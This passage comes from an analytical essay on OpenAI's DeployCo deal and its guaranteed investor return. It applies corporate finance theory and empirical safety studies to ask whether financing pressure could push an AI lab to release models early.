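Another explanation is that the investors thought the promise was much riskier than a typical business loan. If they expected to earn only 9.9% a year on average and ignored any gain above the floor, they would have had to see about a 28% chance of getting nothing from either DeployCo or OpenAI. That seems high for a company raising money on OpenAI's scale, so the first explanation is probably at least partly right. Or the return may not compound, which would reduce the value of the promise to about $4.7 billion.

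### How much $9 billion matters to OpenAI

The guarantee is tiny relative to OpenAI's valuation. The compounded floor is about 0.7% of the $1.25 trillion that Deutscher reported in November, and OpenAI would not owe it until 2031.

But whatever its valuation, OpenAI would need cash to pay, unless the contract lets it pay in shares. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026). At that pace, $8.96 billion would have covered about seven months. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion over the whole year, which would make the same sum last about ten weeks.

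OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, up from $40 billion three months earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. The increase came from a funding round, not the business. Paying the floor would have used about 12% of the March total, or 7% of the $130 billion that OpenAI reportedly held later in the year.

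OpenAI's cash burn forecasts have changed by far more than the $9 billion floor. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company raised its estimate of total burn through 2030 by about $111 billion, more than twelve times the floor. The same forecast put burn at $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027. If the $45 billion that OpenAI now expects for 2026 measures the same thing, its forecast for that year alone has risen by $20 billion, more than twice the floor.

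Paying late would not cost much by these standards either. If the return kept compounding after the five years, a three-month delay would add about $0.37 billion, or $4 million a day. OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026 is over $120 million a day. So even if delaying a model's release also delayed the payout, the growth in the guaranteed return would be a small part of the cost.

The comparison is less reassuring if OpenAI has to buy out all the investors at once. TPG has often ended partnerships with large companies through buyouts like this. Its president, Sisitsky, was not discussing DeployCo, but he told analysts that TPG had sold Intersect Power to Google and OneOncology to the drug distributor Cencora, its partner in that business, and that the original agreements had anticipated both sales. Some of these partnerships also have clear time frames.

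In a buyout, OpenAI can need much more cash than it loses. If DeployCo is worth $20 billion in 2031, the investors' shares are worth $5.7 billion, and OpenAI pays $8.96 billion for them. It loses only $3.2 billion, since it now owns the shares. If DeployCo is worth $42 billion, a buyout would take $12 billion in cash and involve no loss, though the investors might then be able to sell to someone else.

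How much the floor matters will therefore depend on OpenAI's condition in 2031. If OpenAI were profitable, it could pay the floor without much trouble. If it were about to fail, it would owe far more than $9 billion for computing power, so the floor would probably have little effect on its decisions. The floor could matter most if OpenAI were solvent but short of cash and new investors were reluctant. OpenAI's difficulty in filling its latest funding round makes that easier to imagine, but a few months of slow fundraising are weak evidence about 2031.

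### What each party now cares about

A guarantee usually makes investors less interested in how a business is doing. If DeployCo seems certain to end up below $31.4 billion, the investors have little reason to check its accounts, question its acquisitions or press it to grow faster, because they will get the same sum anyway. They have more reason to watch OpenAI's finances.

DeployCo's future value is uncertain, so the investors still have some financial interest in its growth. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard method for pricing options, can roughly estimate how much. Suppose that the investors' shares were really worth $4 billion at the start, interest rates are 4%, OpenAI is certain to pay, and DeployCo's value has a volatility of 60% a year, which is a guess for a young technology business. If the shares then gain $100 in value, the investors' whole stake, with the floor and the invented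 cap, gains only about $9. It gains about $23 with a cap of five times the investment, and about $59 with no cap. The level of the cap therefore has a large effect on how hard the investors would push for growth.

OpenAI has more reason than an ordinary majority owner to care about DeployCo's value, but it can also move money from DeployCo to itself by charging more for the use of its models. While a solvent OpenAI is covering the floor, an extra dollar in charges brings it no net gain, because it bears DeployCo's losses. Between the floor and the cap, OpenAI gains a net 29 cents at the investors' expense. If only DeployCo guaranteed the floor and it was worth less than $8.96 billion, OpenAI would gain the full dollar. Investors with a weak guarantee therefore need much stronger protection against such charges than investors with a good one.

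Private equity firms also have a stake through the companies they own. Suppose a company owned entirely by TPG's funds pays DeployCo $10 million more than the work is worth. If DeployCo ends up below $31.4 billion, OpenAI gets the whole benefit. Between the floor and the cap, the outside investors together get back $2.9 million, and TPG receives only part of that. So TPG has almost no reason to make its companies overpay. If anything, it would prefer DeployCo to charge them too little, since the guarantee protects its return.

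TPG gains much more if DeployCo does good work than if it charges high prices. If DeployCo permanently cut the same company's costs by $10 million a year, and a buyer would pay ten times annual profit, the company would be worth $100 million more. On a hypothetical $1 billion investment in DeployCo, the guaranteed minimum return, compounded over five years, would earn TPG $1.24 billion. A rise of less than half a percent in the value of the $327 billion of assets TPG manages would be worth as much, although those assets include loans and property that DeployCo can do little to improve. In both cases, most of the gain would go to the pension funds and other investors whose money TPG manages.

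This separate stake gives the investors reasons to pressure DeployCo even when the floor makes them indifferent to its profits. They would want DeployCo to serve their own companies first and with its best engineers, because it does not have enough engineers for everyone. A firm whose companies compete with AI-based products might also want the newest models early. How strongly an investor feels about this probably depends more on what it owns than on the 17.5%.

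TPG also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. As an OpenAI shareholder, it bears a small part of the cost of its own guarantee. It would also lose if the guarantee seriously damaged OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be flexible about payment. But different TPG funds may hold the guaranteed investment and the OpenAI shares for different clients, in which case TPG could not simply give up money in one to protect the other.

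The consulting firms have other reasons to invest. Capgemini (2026) told its shareholders that the investment would help it win a larger share of the market for AI projects and give it "closer access to OpenAI's frontier research". It could get these benefits even if DeployCo made no money. But DeployCo competes with consulting firms for work, and Axios suggested that they might be funding their own replacement. If so, a successful DeployCo could cost them more in lost business than they would earn from the capped return.

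Goldman Sachs may have had another motive. Axios reported that investors in either lab's venture were said to be barred from investing in the other. Goldman was apparently an exception, which Axios suggested was because both labs wanted its help with their share listings. The fees from such work do not depend on DeployCo's value.

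## What corporate finance predicts about the timing of releases

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether the way a company raises money changes what it does afterwards. The standard starting point is a result showing that, under certain assumptions, it doesn't. Most later theories drop one of those assumptions, and each dropped assumption is worth checking in a deal like DeployCo's.

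Suppose a lab has finished a new model and can release it now or test it for three more months. If the lab releases it now, the model has an 80% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. If the lab waits, competitors catch up a little and a successful release earns only 85, but the chance of success rises to 98%. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be a million dollars or a hundred million.

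Releasing now earns 80 on average, and waiting earns 83.3. A lab that owes nothing and wants to maximize its average earnings therefore waits, which earns it 3.3 more on average.

### Why the financing might not matter

Suppose the lab owes investors 40 and is certain to pay, using other income if the model fails. Releasing now leaves it with 40 on average, and waiting leaves it with 43.3. Waiting is still worth 3.3 more, because the debt is a sunk cost that the lab pays either way.

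Modigliani and Miller (1958), in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, proved a general version of this. A company that acts for its shareholders should invest only if the expected return is at least what investors could get from equally risky assets. That threshold is "completely unaffected by the type of security used" to pay for the investment. Their proof covers bonds, retained earnings and ordinary shares, and a footnote extends it to preferred stock, probably the standard instrument closest to the DeployCo stake.

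One of their examples starts with a debt-free company that expects to earn 1,000 a year. It is worth 10,000, because investors want a 10% return from companies that risky. The company finds a project that costs 100 and should earn 8 a year, and it can borrow the 100 at 4%. Investors will pay only 80 for an extra 8 a year at that level of risk, so the company's total value rises to 10,080. The lenders own 100 of that, which leaves the shares worth 9,980. The shareholders lose 20 even though the project should earn more than the interest on the loan. By the same reasoning, an expensive promise of 17.5% a year does not make a premature release worthwhile.

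Miller liked to explain the idea with a joke about the baseball player Yogi Berra, which Gifford (1998) retold in *CFO Magazine*. Berra is asked whether he wants his pizza cut into quarters or eighths, and he picks eighths because he is hungry.

The result needs strong assumptions, including competitive markets and no taxes. Modigliani and Miller also warned that their analysis compares settled situations and does not follow a company through time. They thought this limitation was especially important for this result, and it matters here because the question is when to release a model. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, identified a bigger problem. The theorem assumes that the odds of good and bad earnings don't depend on who holds claims on the company, but if the financing changes what managers choose to do, it changes those odds too.

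### When investors would bear part of the loss

Now suppose the lab owes 40 but the investors can collect only from this model's earnings. If the model fails, the investors get nothing and the owners lose nothing further. Releasing now gives the owners an 80% chance of 60, or 48 on average. Waiting gives them a 98% chance of 45, or 44.1 on average, so they release now.

The investors would have received 39.2 on average if the lab had waited, but they get 32 because it released early. They lose 7.2, of which 3.9 goes to the owners and the other 3.3 goes to no one.

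Jensen and Meckling compared this behaviour, known as risk shifting, to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own. They wrote that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would favour long shots. They explained the motive with option pricing. Shareholders in an indebted company in effect hold a call option, since they can buy the company back from its lenders by paying the debt. Options gain value as the outcome becomes more uncertain, so shareholders may prefer a riskier project even if it is worth less on average.

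The size of the debt matters less than the part that nobody would pay if the model failed. Call that part U. Releasing now raises the probability of failure by 18 percentage points, so it saves the owners 0.18 × U on average, and they give up the 3.3 that waiting is worth. They release early if

0.18 × U > 3.3

which happens once U exceeds about 18.3. The table keeps the debt at 40 and varies how much the investors can collect from the lab's other assets.

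| What investors can collect if the model fails | Owners' average if they release now | Owners' average if they wait | Owners' choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 48 | 44.1 | Release |
| 10 | 46 | 43.9 | Release |
| 30 | 42 | 43.5 | Wait |
| The full 40 | 40 | 43.3 | Wait |

Recourse doesn't have to cover the whole debt to remove the motive. Here, 21.7 is enough.

Under the formula, a small debt can also change a close decision. If the model would earn 82 after the extra testing instead of 85, waiting would be worth only 0.36, and an uncovered debt of 2 would be enough to change the decision. The lab and its investors lose little money when such a close decision is wrong, though other people may lose a lot.

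OpenAI's guarantee does not meet the condition for risk shifting as long as investors have recourse to the whole company and the company can pay, as it easily could at present. If a failed release could bankrupt OpenAI, U would no longer be zero. But the guaranteed minimum is tiny compared with what OpenAI has committed to pay for computing power. Those commitments are not quite debt, since OpenAI gets computing power in return and might renegotiate, but a nearly insolvent OpenAI would have most of the same reasons to gamble even without DeployCo.

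If investors expect the lab to release early, they will pay only 32 for the promise of 40 instead of 39.2 (ignoring interest), so the lab's owners bear the 3.3 loss. Jensen and Meckling concluded that owners should be willing to pay to make a promise of good behaviour believable. Our lab would spend up to 3.3 on, say, an outside auditor with the power to hold back the release. Contract clauses could provide some of the same protection, but Jensen and Meckling thought that clauses strong enough to protect lenders completely would have to cover most of how the company operates, which would leave the lenders more or less running it.

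Without such a commitment, the lab can raise at most about 18 from investors who expect it to wait, because promising them more than 18.3 would make it want to release.

### Safety work that mostly benefits investors

A lab that has already decided to release a model now can still choose how much to spend on safety first. Suppose the model earns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and a safety measure costing 3 raises the probability of success from 80% to 85%. The measure adds 5 to average earnings, so a debt-free lab pays for it. If investors have a claim of 60 on the model's earnings and on nothing else, the owners keep 40 when the model succeeds. The measure is then worth 3 to the investors and 2 to the owners, who skip it because they would bear the full cost of 3.

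Myers was the first to analyse this problem formally, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (working paper 1976, published 1977). Economists now call the problem debt overhang. In the example, the owners stop paying for the measure once the claim is above 40.

Myers used "investment" broadly to include maintenance, recruitment, training and any other optional spending, so safety testing counts. He found that only risky debt distorts decisions about such spending. A company whose lenders are certain to be repaid decides as it would without debt.

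Whether debt overhang arises also depends on when the debt falls due. If it falls due before the company has to decide on an investment, and the company can't pay, the lenders take over and make the investment themselves if it is worthwhile. Overhang arises when the debt falls due after the opportunity has passed. DeployCo's investors reportedly leave in 2031, so nearly every release decision OpenAI makes before then comes in the period when overhang is possible.

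Myers doubted that a contract could solve the problem, and wrote that "no sane lawyer" would draft a clause requiring managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions." Because of limited liability, lenders can't make shareholders put in more money unless each shareholder personally agrees to it. Lenders also can't tell whether an investment is worthwhile, because the estimate comes from the managers.

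OpenAI's guarantee largely solves the first of these difficulties, because DeployCo's main shareholder has agreed to pay. In the example, a solvent guarantor must pay 60 whenever the model fails, so it gains the full 5 from the safety measure and funds it. Ordinary shares would give the lab a weaker incentive. If outside shareholders owned half the business and the lab alone paid for the measure, the lab would gain only 2.5 and would skip it.

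Even without a guarantor, the two sides could bargain. The investors gain 3 from the measure, so everyone would be better off if they paid half of its cost. Such bargaining is common. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, cites a finding by Roberts and Sufi that companies renegotiate over 90% of their long-term debt before it is due. But he notes that renegotiating is harder with many creditors than with a few. A lab with 19 investors and three months to decide might not reach a deal.

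Debt overhang does not clearly bring releases forward, because it makes owners reluctant to spend on training the next model as well as on safety. A heavily indebted lab might cut its safety measures and still release later than it otherwise would, because it did not pay for the computing power.

### A solvent lab that runs short of cash

Recourse to a solvent parent removes the motives for risk shifting and debt overhang, but it doesn't ensure that the lab has cash when a bill is due. Suppose our lab will certainly pay everything it owes, but a bill for 15 falls due during the three months of testing. The lab can cover the bill from early sales if it releases now, but it has to raise the 15 from outsiders if it waits.

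Waiting is worth 3.3, which is 22% of 15, so the lab releases early if raising the money costs it more than 22% above a fair price.

A cost of 22% is a lot to pay for three months of cash. In *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*, Myers and Majluf (1984) explain why outside money can be so expensive. Managers know more than investors about what the company is worth, so investors may suspect that a company selling shares thinks they are overpriced. They offer less, and the company may then give up a good investment rather than sell at that price. For our lab, the 22% cost means selling shares for 15 that the managers believe are worth 18.3, a discount of about 18%. A lab that has just postponed a model might face an even larger discount, because outsiders can't easily tell a careful lab from one whose model is disappointing.

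How much this matters depends on how much cash the company has. Bolton describes a model he built with Hui Chen and Neng Wang in which outside money is costly. A company with plenty of cash relative to its capital behaves as if it had no financing problem. When cash is low, the company invests too little, may sell assets at a steep discount, and turns to outside investors only as a last resort.

A cash squeeze requires neither insolvency nor limited liability. OpenAI's guarantee could meet the conditions for one, but only if the payment fell due close to a release decision and the new model brought in cash quickly. The guarantee may not require any cash before 2031.

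If the investors let OpenAI pay three months late at the same 17.5% a year, the delay would cost about 4.1%. In the example, postponing the bill of 15 would cost 0.6, well below the 3.3 that waiting is worth. The cost would reach 3.3, or 22% of the bill, after a delay of about 15 months. If OpenAI can't postpone payment, it depends on whatever financing investors or lenders will offer at the time.

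OpenAI's ordinary spending is a larger source of pressure, since three months of it use more cash than the entire floor.

### Investors who can refuse to put in more

A lab that will need more money later also has to consider what its investors expect to see. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) studies investors who commit in advance to stop funding a company if it performs poorly. In Bolton's later account, the investors cannot see how much the company earned, so it could claim a bad year and keep the money. To prevent this, they offer new loans only if the company repays the old ones.

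Suppose our lab owes nothing, but its investors will review it in three months and may provide new funding worth 10 to it. If the lab releases now, it has an 80% chance of having a success to show them, which raises its average payoff from 80 to 88. If it waits, it will have nothing to show at the review. If the investors then refuse to continue, waiting is worth only 83.3, so the lab releases early. Any new funding worth more than about 4.1 has this effect. But if the investors postpone their review until they can see how the tested model does, waiting is worth 93.1 and the lab waits. A threat to stop funding can therefore lead to more testing or less, depending on when the review takes place.

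DeployCo's investors probably have little to threaten OpenAI with. They seem to have paid most of their money already and reportedly cannot leave for five years. However, The Next Web's description suggests that they are paying in instalments, which would give them more power if they could stop paying.

Potential buyers of ordinary shares in OpenAI's next funding round have promised it nothing and can walk away after a disappointing quarter. So a lab that relies on ordinary shares could face more pressure to show quick results than one with a five-year guaranteed investment. Listed companies face similar pressure. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) cites a survey in which most financial executives said they would pass up a worthwhile project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast.

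Bolton and Scharfstein focused mainly on competitors. If a rival knows that investors will leave a company after poor results, it has a reason to cause them, for example by cutting prices shortly before the review. Investors can reduce this temptation by being more lenient, but then the company's managers have less reason to perform well.

Manso's theory is about how an early cut-off affects the kind of work people choose. As an invented example, suppose a team works for two periods and has a familiar method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of succeeding in the first period, but a success shows that it is good and raises its chance to 80% in the second. If it fails, the team goes back to the familiar method. The team can expect 1 success if it uses the familiar method throughout and 1.02 if it tries the new one first, so trying the new one is slightly better.

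If investors end the project after a first-period failure, the expected number of successes falls to 0.75 with the familiar method and 0.72 with the new one, so the team now chooses the familiar method. Manso concludes that people who pay for innovation should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. The threat of early termination does not always discourage new ideas, though, because it also deters shirking.

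For a lab, the new method could be an unproven approach to safety testing that may find nothing in its first few months. Early financial targets would discourage it. But the new method could also be releasing a new model, if the familiar way to earn money is installing existing ones. In that case, early targets would make the lab less keen to release it.

DeployCo's investors look patient by Manso's standard, because the public reports include no targets before the fifth year. But his theory is about the people who do the work, and the reports do not cover what DeployCo rewards its managers for.

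### Competitors and debt

The example so far assumes that competitors' behavior is fixed and reduces the model's earnings from 100 to 85. In reality, competitors respond, and they may have debts too.

Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, modelled two companies that choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be. If a company can't cover its debts, its lenders take its profits, so its shareholders get nothing in a weak market whatever it produced. They therefore choose the output that suits a strong market, which is usually higher. Brander and Lewis compared this to a football team that takes unusual chances when it is losing late in the game, because it can't do worse than lose.

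If both companies borrow, each produces more than would be best for the two together, and more debt makes this worse. Debt has the opposite effect, making companies less aggressive, if the aggressive choice pays off mainly in bad times. Advertising may be an example, since it can raise sales more when demand is weak. In the release example, releasing early earns more in the good outcome, so debt makes the lab more aggressive. But if a lab released early mainly to limit its losses when customers were leaving, indebted owners would value early release less, because their investors would bear part of those losses anyway.

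One lab's debt can also affect a competitor that has none. Suppose our lab is debt-free but its indebted rival releases early and takes some of its customers. If waiting now earns 81 instead of 85, our lab's average from waiting falls to 79.4, and it releases early too. But if the rival's release also cuts the earnings from releasing now from 100 to 95, our lab's average from an early release falls to 76, and it waits. Brander and Lewis predict this kind of response, in which the other company produces less. To predict a race in which every lab hurries because one did, a model must assume that being late reduces earnings much more than sharing the market does.

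The theory depends on limited liability, so a guarantee from a solvent OpenAI does not meet its conditions, or those for risk shifting. Economists also disagree about whether debt makes companies more or less aggressive. Povel and Raith (2004) list models of both kinds, and one in which debt can have either effect.

### Reasons a fixed claim might slow a release

In 1986 Jensen argued that debt can be good for a company that has more cash than worthwhile projects. Its managers tend to spend the surplus on unprofitable growth, and debt forces them to hand the cash to lenders instead. OpenAI's business doesn't produce surplus cash, but the company holds a lot of its investors' money, so a version of the argument could apply. An early payment date might stop managers from starting an expensive training run mainly to keep up with a competitor, which would slow releases. It might also lead them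 to cut safety research that brings in no revenue, but a payment due in 2031 has little of either effect now.

Managers may also fear default more than shareholders do. In the earlier example of the lab that owes 40 with no recourse, the owners gain 3.9 from releasing early, while the probability of default rises from 2% to 20%. They wait if a default would cost them more than 21.7 in other ways, such as lost customers or legal fees. The threshold is the same as in the recourse example because anything the owners would lose in a failure has the same effect.

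The manager who decides when to release usually owns only a small part of the company. If one unit is $100 million and the chief executive owns 1% of the lab, releasing early is worth $3.9 million to them. If they would lose their job in a default and value that job at more than $21.7 million, they have a personal reason to wait.

But more debt doesn't necessarily mean more caution. In *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly*, Brander and Lewis (1988) found that when bankruptcy costs are fixed, a company produces more as its debt grows. When the costs are proportional, it produces less at first, then more once its debt passes some point.

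The payment date can also reverse the effect of a manager's fear of default. If the 40 is due before a delayed model could earn anything, and nobody will lend to the lab, waiting makes default certain. Releasing now carries only a 20% risk of default, so a manager who fears it will release. The same manager might therefore hold back a model two years before the payment is due but rush one out in the last few months.

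The cap on investors' profits could also make a lab more careful. The lab keeps all profits above the cap, so it has more to lose if a failed release damages a business that would have become very valuable. The indebted lab in the example would wait if a failed release would destroy future profits worth more than 21.7 to its owners.

But the cap can have the opposite effect if the large gains come from releasing early. Suppose that investors own half of our lab's model, with a cap of 40 and no guaranteed minimum. The lab keeps 60 if an early release succeeds and 45 if a delayed one does. It averages 48 from releasing early and 44.1 from waiting, the same as if it owed a debt of 40 without recourse, so it releases early. Without the cap, the lab would get half of the model's value in every outcome and would wait. A solvent lab would also wait if it kept the cap but guaranteed investors 40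 when the model fails, because it would pay them 40 in every outcome.

DeployCo's cap applies only to profits from the venture, so it could affect a model release only if the release made a large difference to DeployCo's value.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Every version of the example leaves out harm to outsiders. The payoffs of 100, 85 and zero are only what the lab and its investors earn, so a failure that injures people or damages other companies counts the same as one that only disappoints customers. Even when the debt-free lab waits, it may therefore still release too early given the possible harm to others.

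Suppose that the model would earn only 80 after three more months of testing. Waiting would then earn 78.4 on average, compared with 80 for releasing now, so a debt-free lab releases now. But if each failure also does harm worth 10 to outsiders, releasing now raises their expected harm by 1.8, because it makes failure 18 percentage points more likely. That is more than the 1.6 the lab gains, so waiting would be better overall. Financing doesn't cause the early release here, since the lab has no debt.

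Courts can correct this by making the lab pay for the harm, but only if the lab has enough money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. In another of his examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and might spend too little on the plant's safety.

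The incentive to take care depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, so more care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Under a negligence rule, an injurer that has taken proper care pays nothing, which gives it a stronger reason to take care. Shavell found that some parties would take full care under this rule even though they could not pay for all the harm they might do.

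Insurance can help, but companies that could cause losses greater than their assets have little reason to buy it. A company with $30,000 in assets that buys full cover for a $100,000 loss spends 70% of its premium on losses it would never have had to pay. Governments can require companies to buy insurance or hold a minimum level of assets, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both as possible solutions. Asset requirements may keep out companies that should be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but it weakens the incentive to be careful when they cannot.

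OpenAI could pay for most ordinary accidents, and its owners would lose a very valuable company if it went bankrupt. Shavell's problem arises when the harm is too large for OpenAI to pay for. The guarantee makes this problem worse, because in a bankruptcy the investors would compete with injured people for the same assets. The effect is slight, because $9 billion is small compared with the harm from a disaster of that size.

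The problem could arise much sooner inside DeployCo. If a faulty installation caused $20 billion of damage, the injured parties might be able to collect only from DeployCo, unless they could show that OpenAI was itself at fault or had agreed to pay. But OpenAI has guaranteed the investors' returns, so it would have to cover their losses from the accident, though not necessarily anyone else's.

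## Evidence from airlines, factories, product recalls and nursing homes

If companies neglect safety when they are short of money, records of accidents, injuries and defective products should show it. Economists have looked for this effect mostly in industries where a regulator counts the failures. The studies below measure what happened to work that, like safety testing, costs money now and brings benefits later. None of them measures how early a company released a product, so they are only indirect evidence about the timing of AI releases.

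### Airlines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

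An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7% fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 at the accident rates of the early 1980s. Lasting differences in how good managers were at both making money and avoiding accidents probably don't explain this, because the estimated effect grew larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years.

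The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines. For the six largest, the main estimate was almost exactly zero, but it was too imprecise to rule out an effect about twice the average for all airlines. It therefore gives little assurance that a company of OpenAI's size would be unaffected.

Rose also looked at incidents from 1981 to 1986, which are hazards that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, a one-point rise in margin cut reported incidents by 4% to 8%. Large airlines reported more incidents when they earned more. But airlines report many of these incidents themselves, so the large ones may just have reported more thoroughly in good years.

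She suggests that large airlines might differ because they find it easier to raise money, or because the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, enforces its standards on them more strictly. The first reason would apply to OpenAI, but the second would apply only if someone outside the lab checked its models as closely.

Lost bags and late flights are far more common than accidents, so they make a drop in effort easier to detect. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, studied both, and allowed for the possibility that bad service causes financial trouble rather than the reverse. Airlines in financial distress mishandled more bags and had fewer on-time arrivals, but bankruptcy did not affect quality in the same way. One plausible reason is that a US airline in bankruptcy can stop paying most of its old debts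 while it reorganises, which leaves more cash for running flights. If so, quality is worst while a company is still struggling to pay. These findings may not apply to safety, because an airline might let punctuality slip long before it cut maintenance.

A later study suggests that safety does not simply rise with profit. Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profitability goal, according to Brigham Young University. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which results were above or below the goal. An airline far below its goal may have stopped trying to reach it that year. Madsen did not think that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target.

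A guaranteed minimum return could become a goal of this kind for DeployCo's managers. But Madsen compared airlines with their own recent performance, not with a promise to investors. Also, a manager who knows that the parent company will cover any shortfall has less reason to push for the last few per cent.

### Workplace injuries

The most detailed evidence on debt comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which matched government injury records from 25,380 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. This is a larger change in injury rates than existing studies have estimated for a safety inspection that ends in a penalty.

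These figures come from comparing each workplace with itself over time, allowing for trends in its industry and state. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw do not consider this strong evidence that debt causes injuries. A fast-growing company may borrow heavily and also have many inexperienced workers.

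They therefore looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax break let US companies bring foreign profits home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35%. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due. When oil prices rose, oil producers had more cash to spend on their other businesses. The table shows the effect each event implies for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which is 14.6% of a company's assets.

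| Event | Workplaces affected | Implied change in injuries | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax break, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | No clear effect in one of two checks that compared workplaces within the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with much debt due in 2008 | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
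| Oil prices, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

The actual changes in cash were smaller than this. The tax break was worth less than a third of that amount to the average company it helped, and injuries fell by about 2.4%. In the tax and oil tests, changes in cash affected injuries more at companies with more debt.

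Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that each injury also reduced the company's value by $99,000, through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other costs. So companies seem to have economised on safety even though they bore much of the cost of injuries themselves. That fits a shortage of cash better than it fits risk shifting, and even a solvent OpenAI could run short of cash.

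Cohn and Wardlaw cite a conflicting 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, in which companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. They point out that the study's sample was small and that it did not compare each company with itself over time. It also measured safety by violations, but a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

Lenders may add to the pressure. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt, and the lender can demand changes if the borrower breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after such violations, and attributes the decline to cost-cutting that lenders push for. A company that breaks a covenant is often in trouble already, so it is hard to separate the lender's influence from the effects of that trouble. DeployCo's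 investors could exert similar pressure only if their contract gives them comparable rights.

### Mines in a boom

Companies also hurry when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that vary for reasons outside the mine. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. Time spent on safety now cost the mine more revenue, because the ore it could have dug in that time was worth more.

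Events that brought mines more cash without making extra output more valuable reduced injuries. So cash shortages and rushes to meet demand both made mines more dangerous, and the rushes generally had the larger effect.

A lab with eager customers, like a mine when prices are high, may have a reason to hurry even if it owes nobody a fixed return. This makes the effect of a guarantee harder to detect, because investors are most willing to fund an installation business when demand for AI is strong. If a lab rushed out a model soon after signing a guaranteed-return deal, demand alone might explain the rush.

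### Product recalls

A recall is probably the closest outcome in these studies to a premature release, since the company has put a defective product on sale. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether the link was causal, they used two outside events that reduced cash flow across a whole industry. They also compared companies by how much of their debt was falling due when the financial crisis began, and found that those with more debt due did worse.

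The number of recalls depends both on how often products fail and on how readily companies withdraw them. A company with heavy debts has a reason to put off an expensive recall, so recall counts could understate how much debt increases defects. But a recall doesn't show why the product was defective. The company might have launched it too early, bought cheap parts or skimped on factory inspections, and only the first is about timing.

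### When private equity firms take over

Private equity firms usually borrow much of the money they use to buy a company, and that company has to repay it. If debt alone determined safety, buyouts would make companies less safe.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, by Gupta, Howell and colleagues, found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised mortality by 11% among patients covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. A simple comparison of death rates would have understated the harm, because the nursing homes took in lower-risk patients after a buyout. To correct for this, the study used how far patients lived from each nursing home. People tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, and living near a particular one should have little to do with how ill they are.

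An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), also compared each home before and after the buyout. It covered more than 12,400 for-profit homes, according to a summary by the Better Care Playbook, a website about health care for people with complex needs.

Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell after the buyouts, which helps to explain the deaths. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, quotes figures from the 2021 version showing that the homes' interest payments rose by about 325% and lease payments by 75%, while cash on hand fell by about 38%. This looks like the squeeze that Cohn and Wardlaw describe, but a buyout changes the owner, the managers and the debts at once, so the study cannot show how much of the harm came from debt. The 11% is also an average for patients whose choice of home depended on distance.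 Gupta and colleagues call the effects nuanced, with harm to some patients and not others.

Hospitals seem to have had similar problems. A review by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) reports research in which private equity ownership raised complications among hospital patients by 25% and cut staff by 11.6%.

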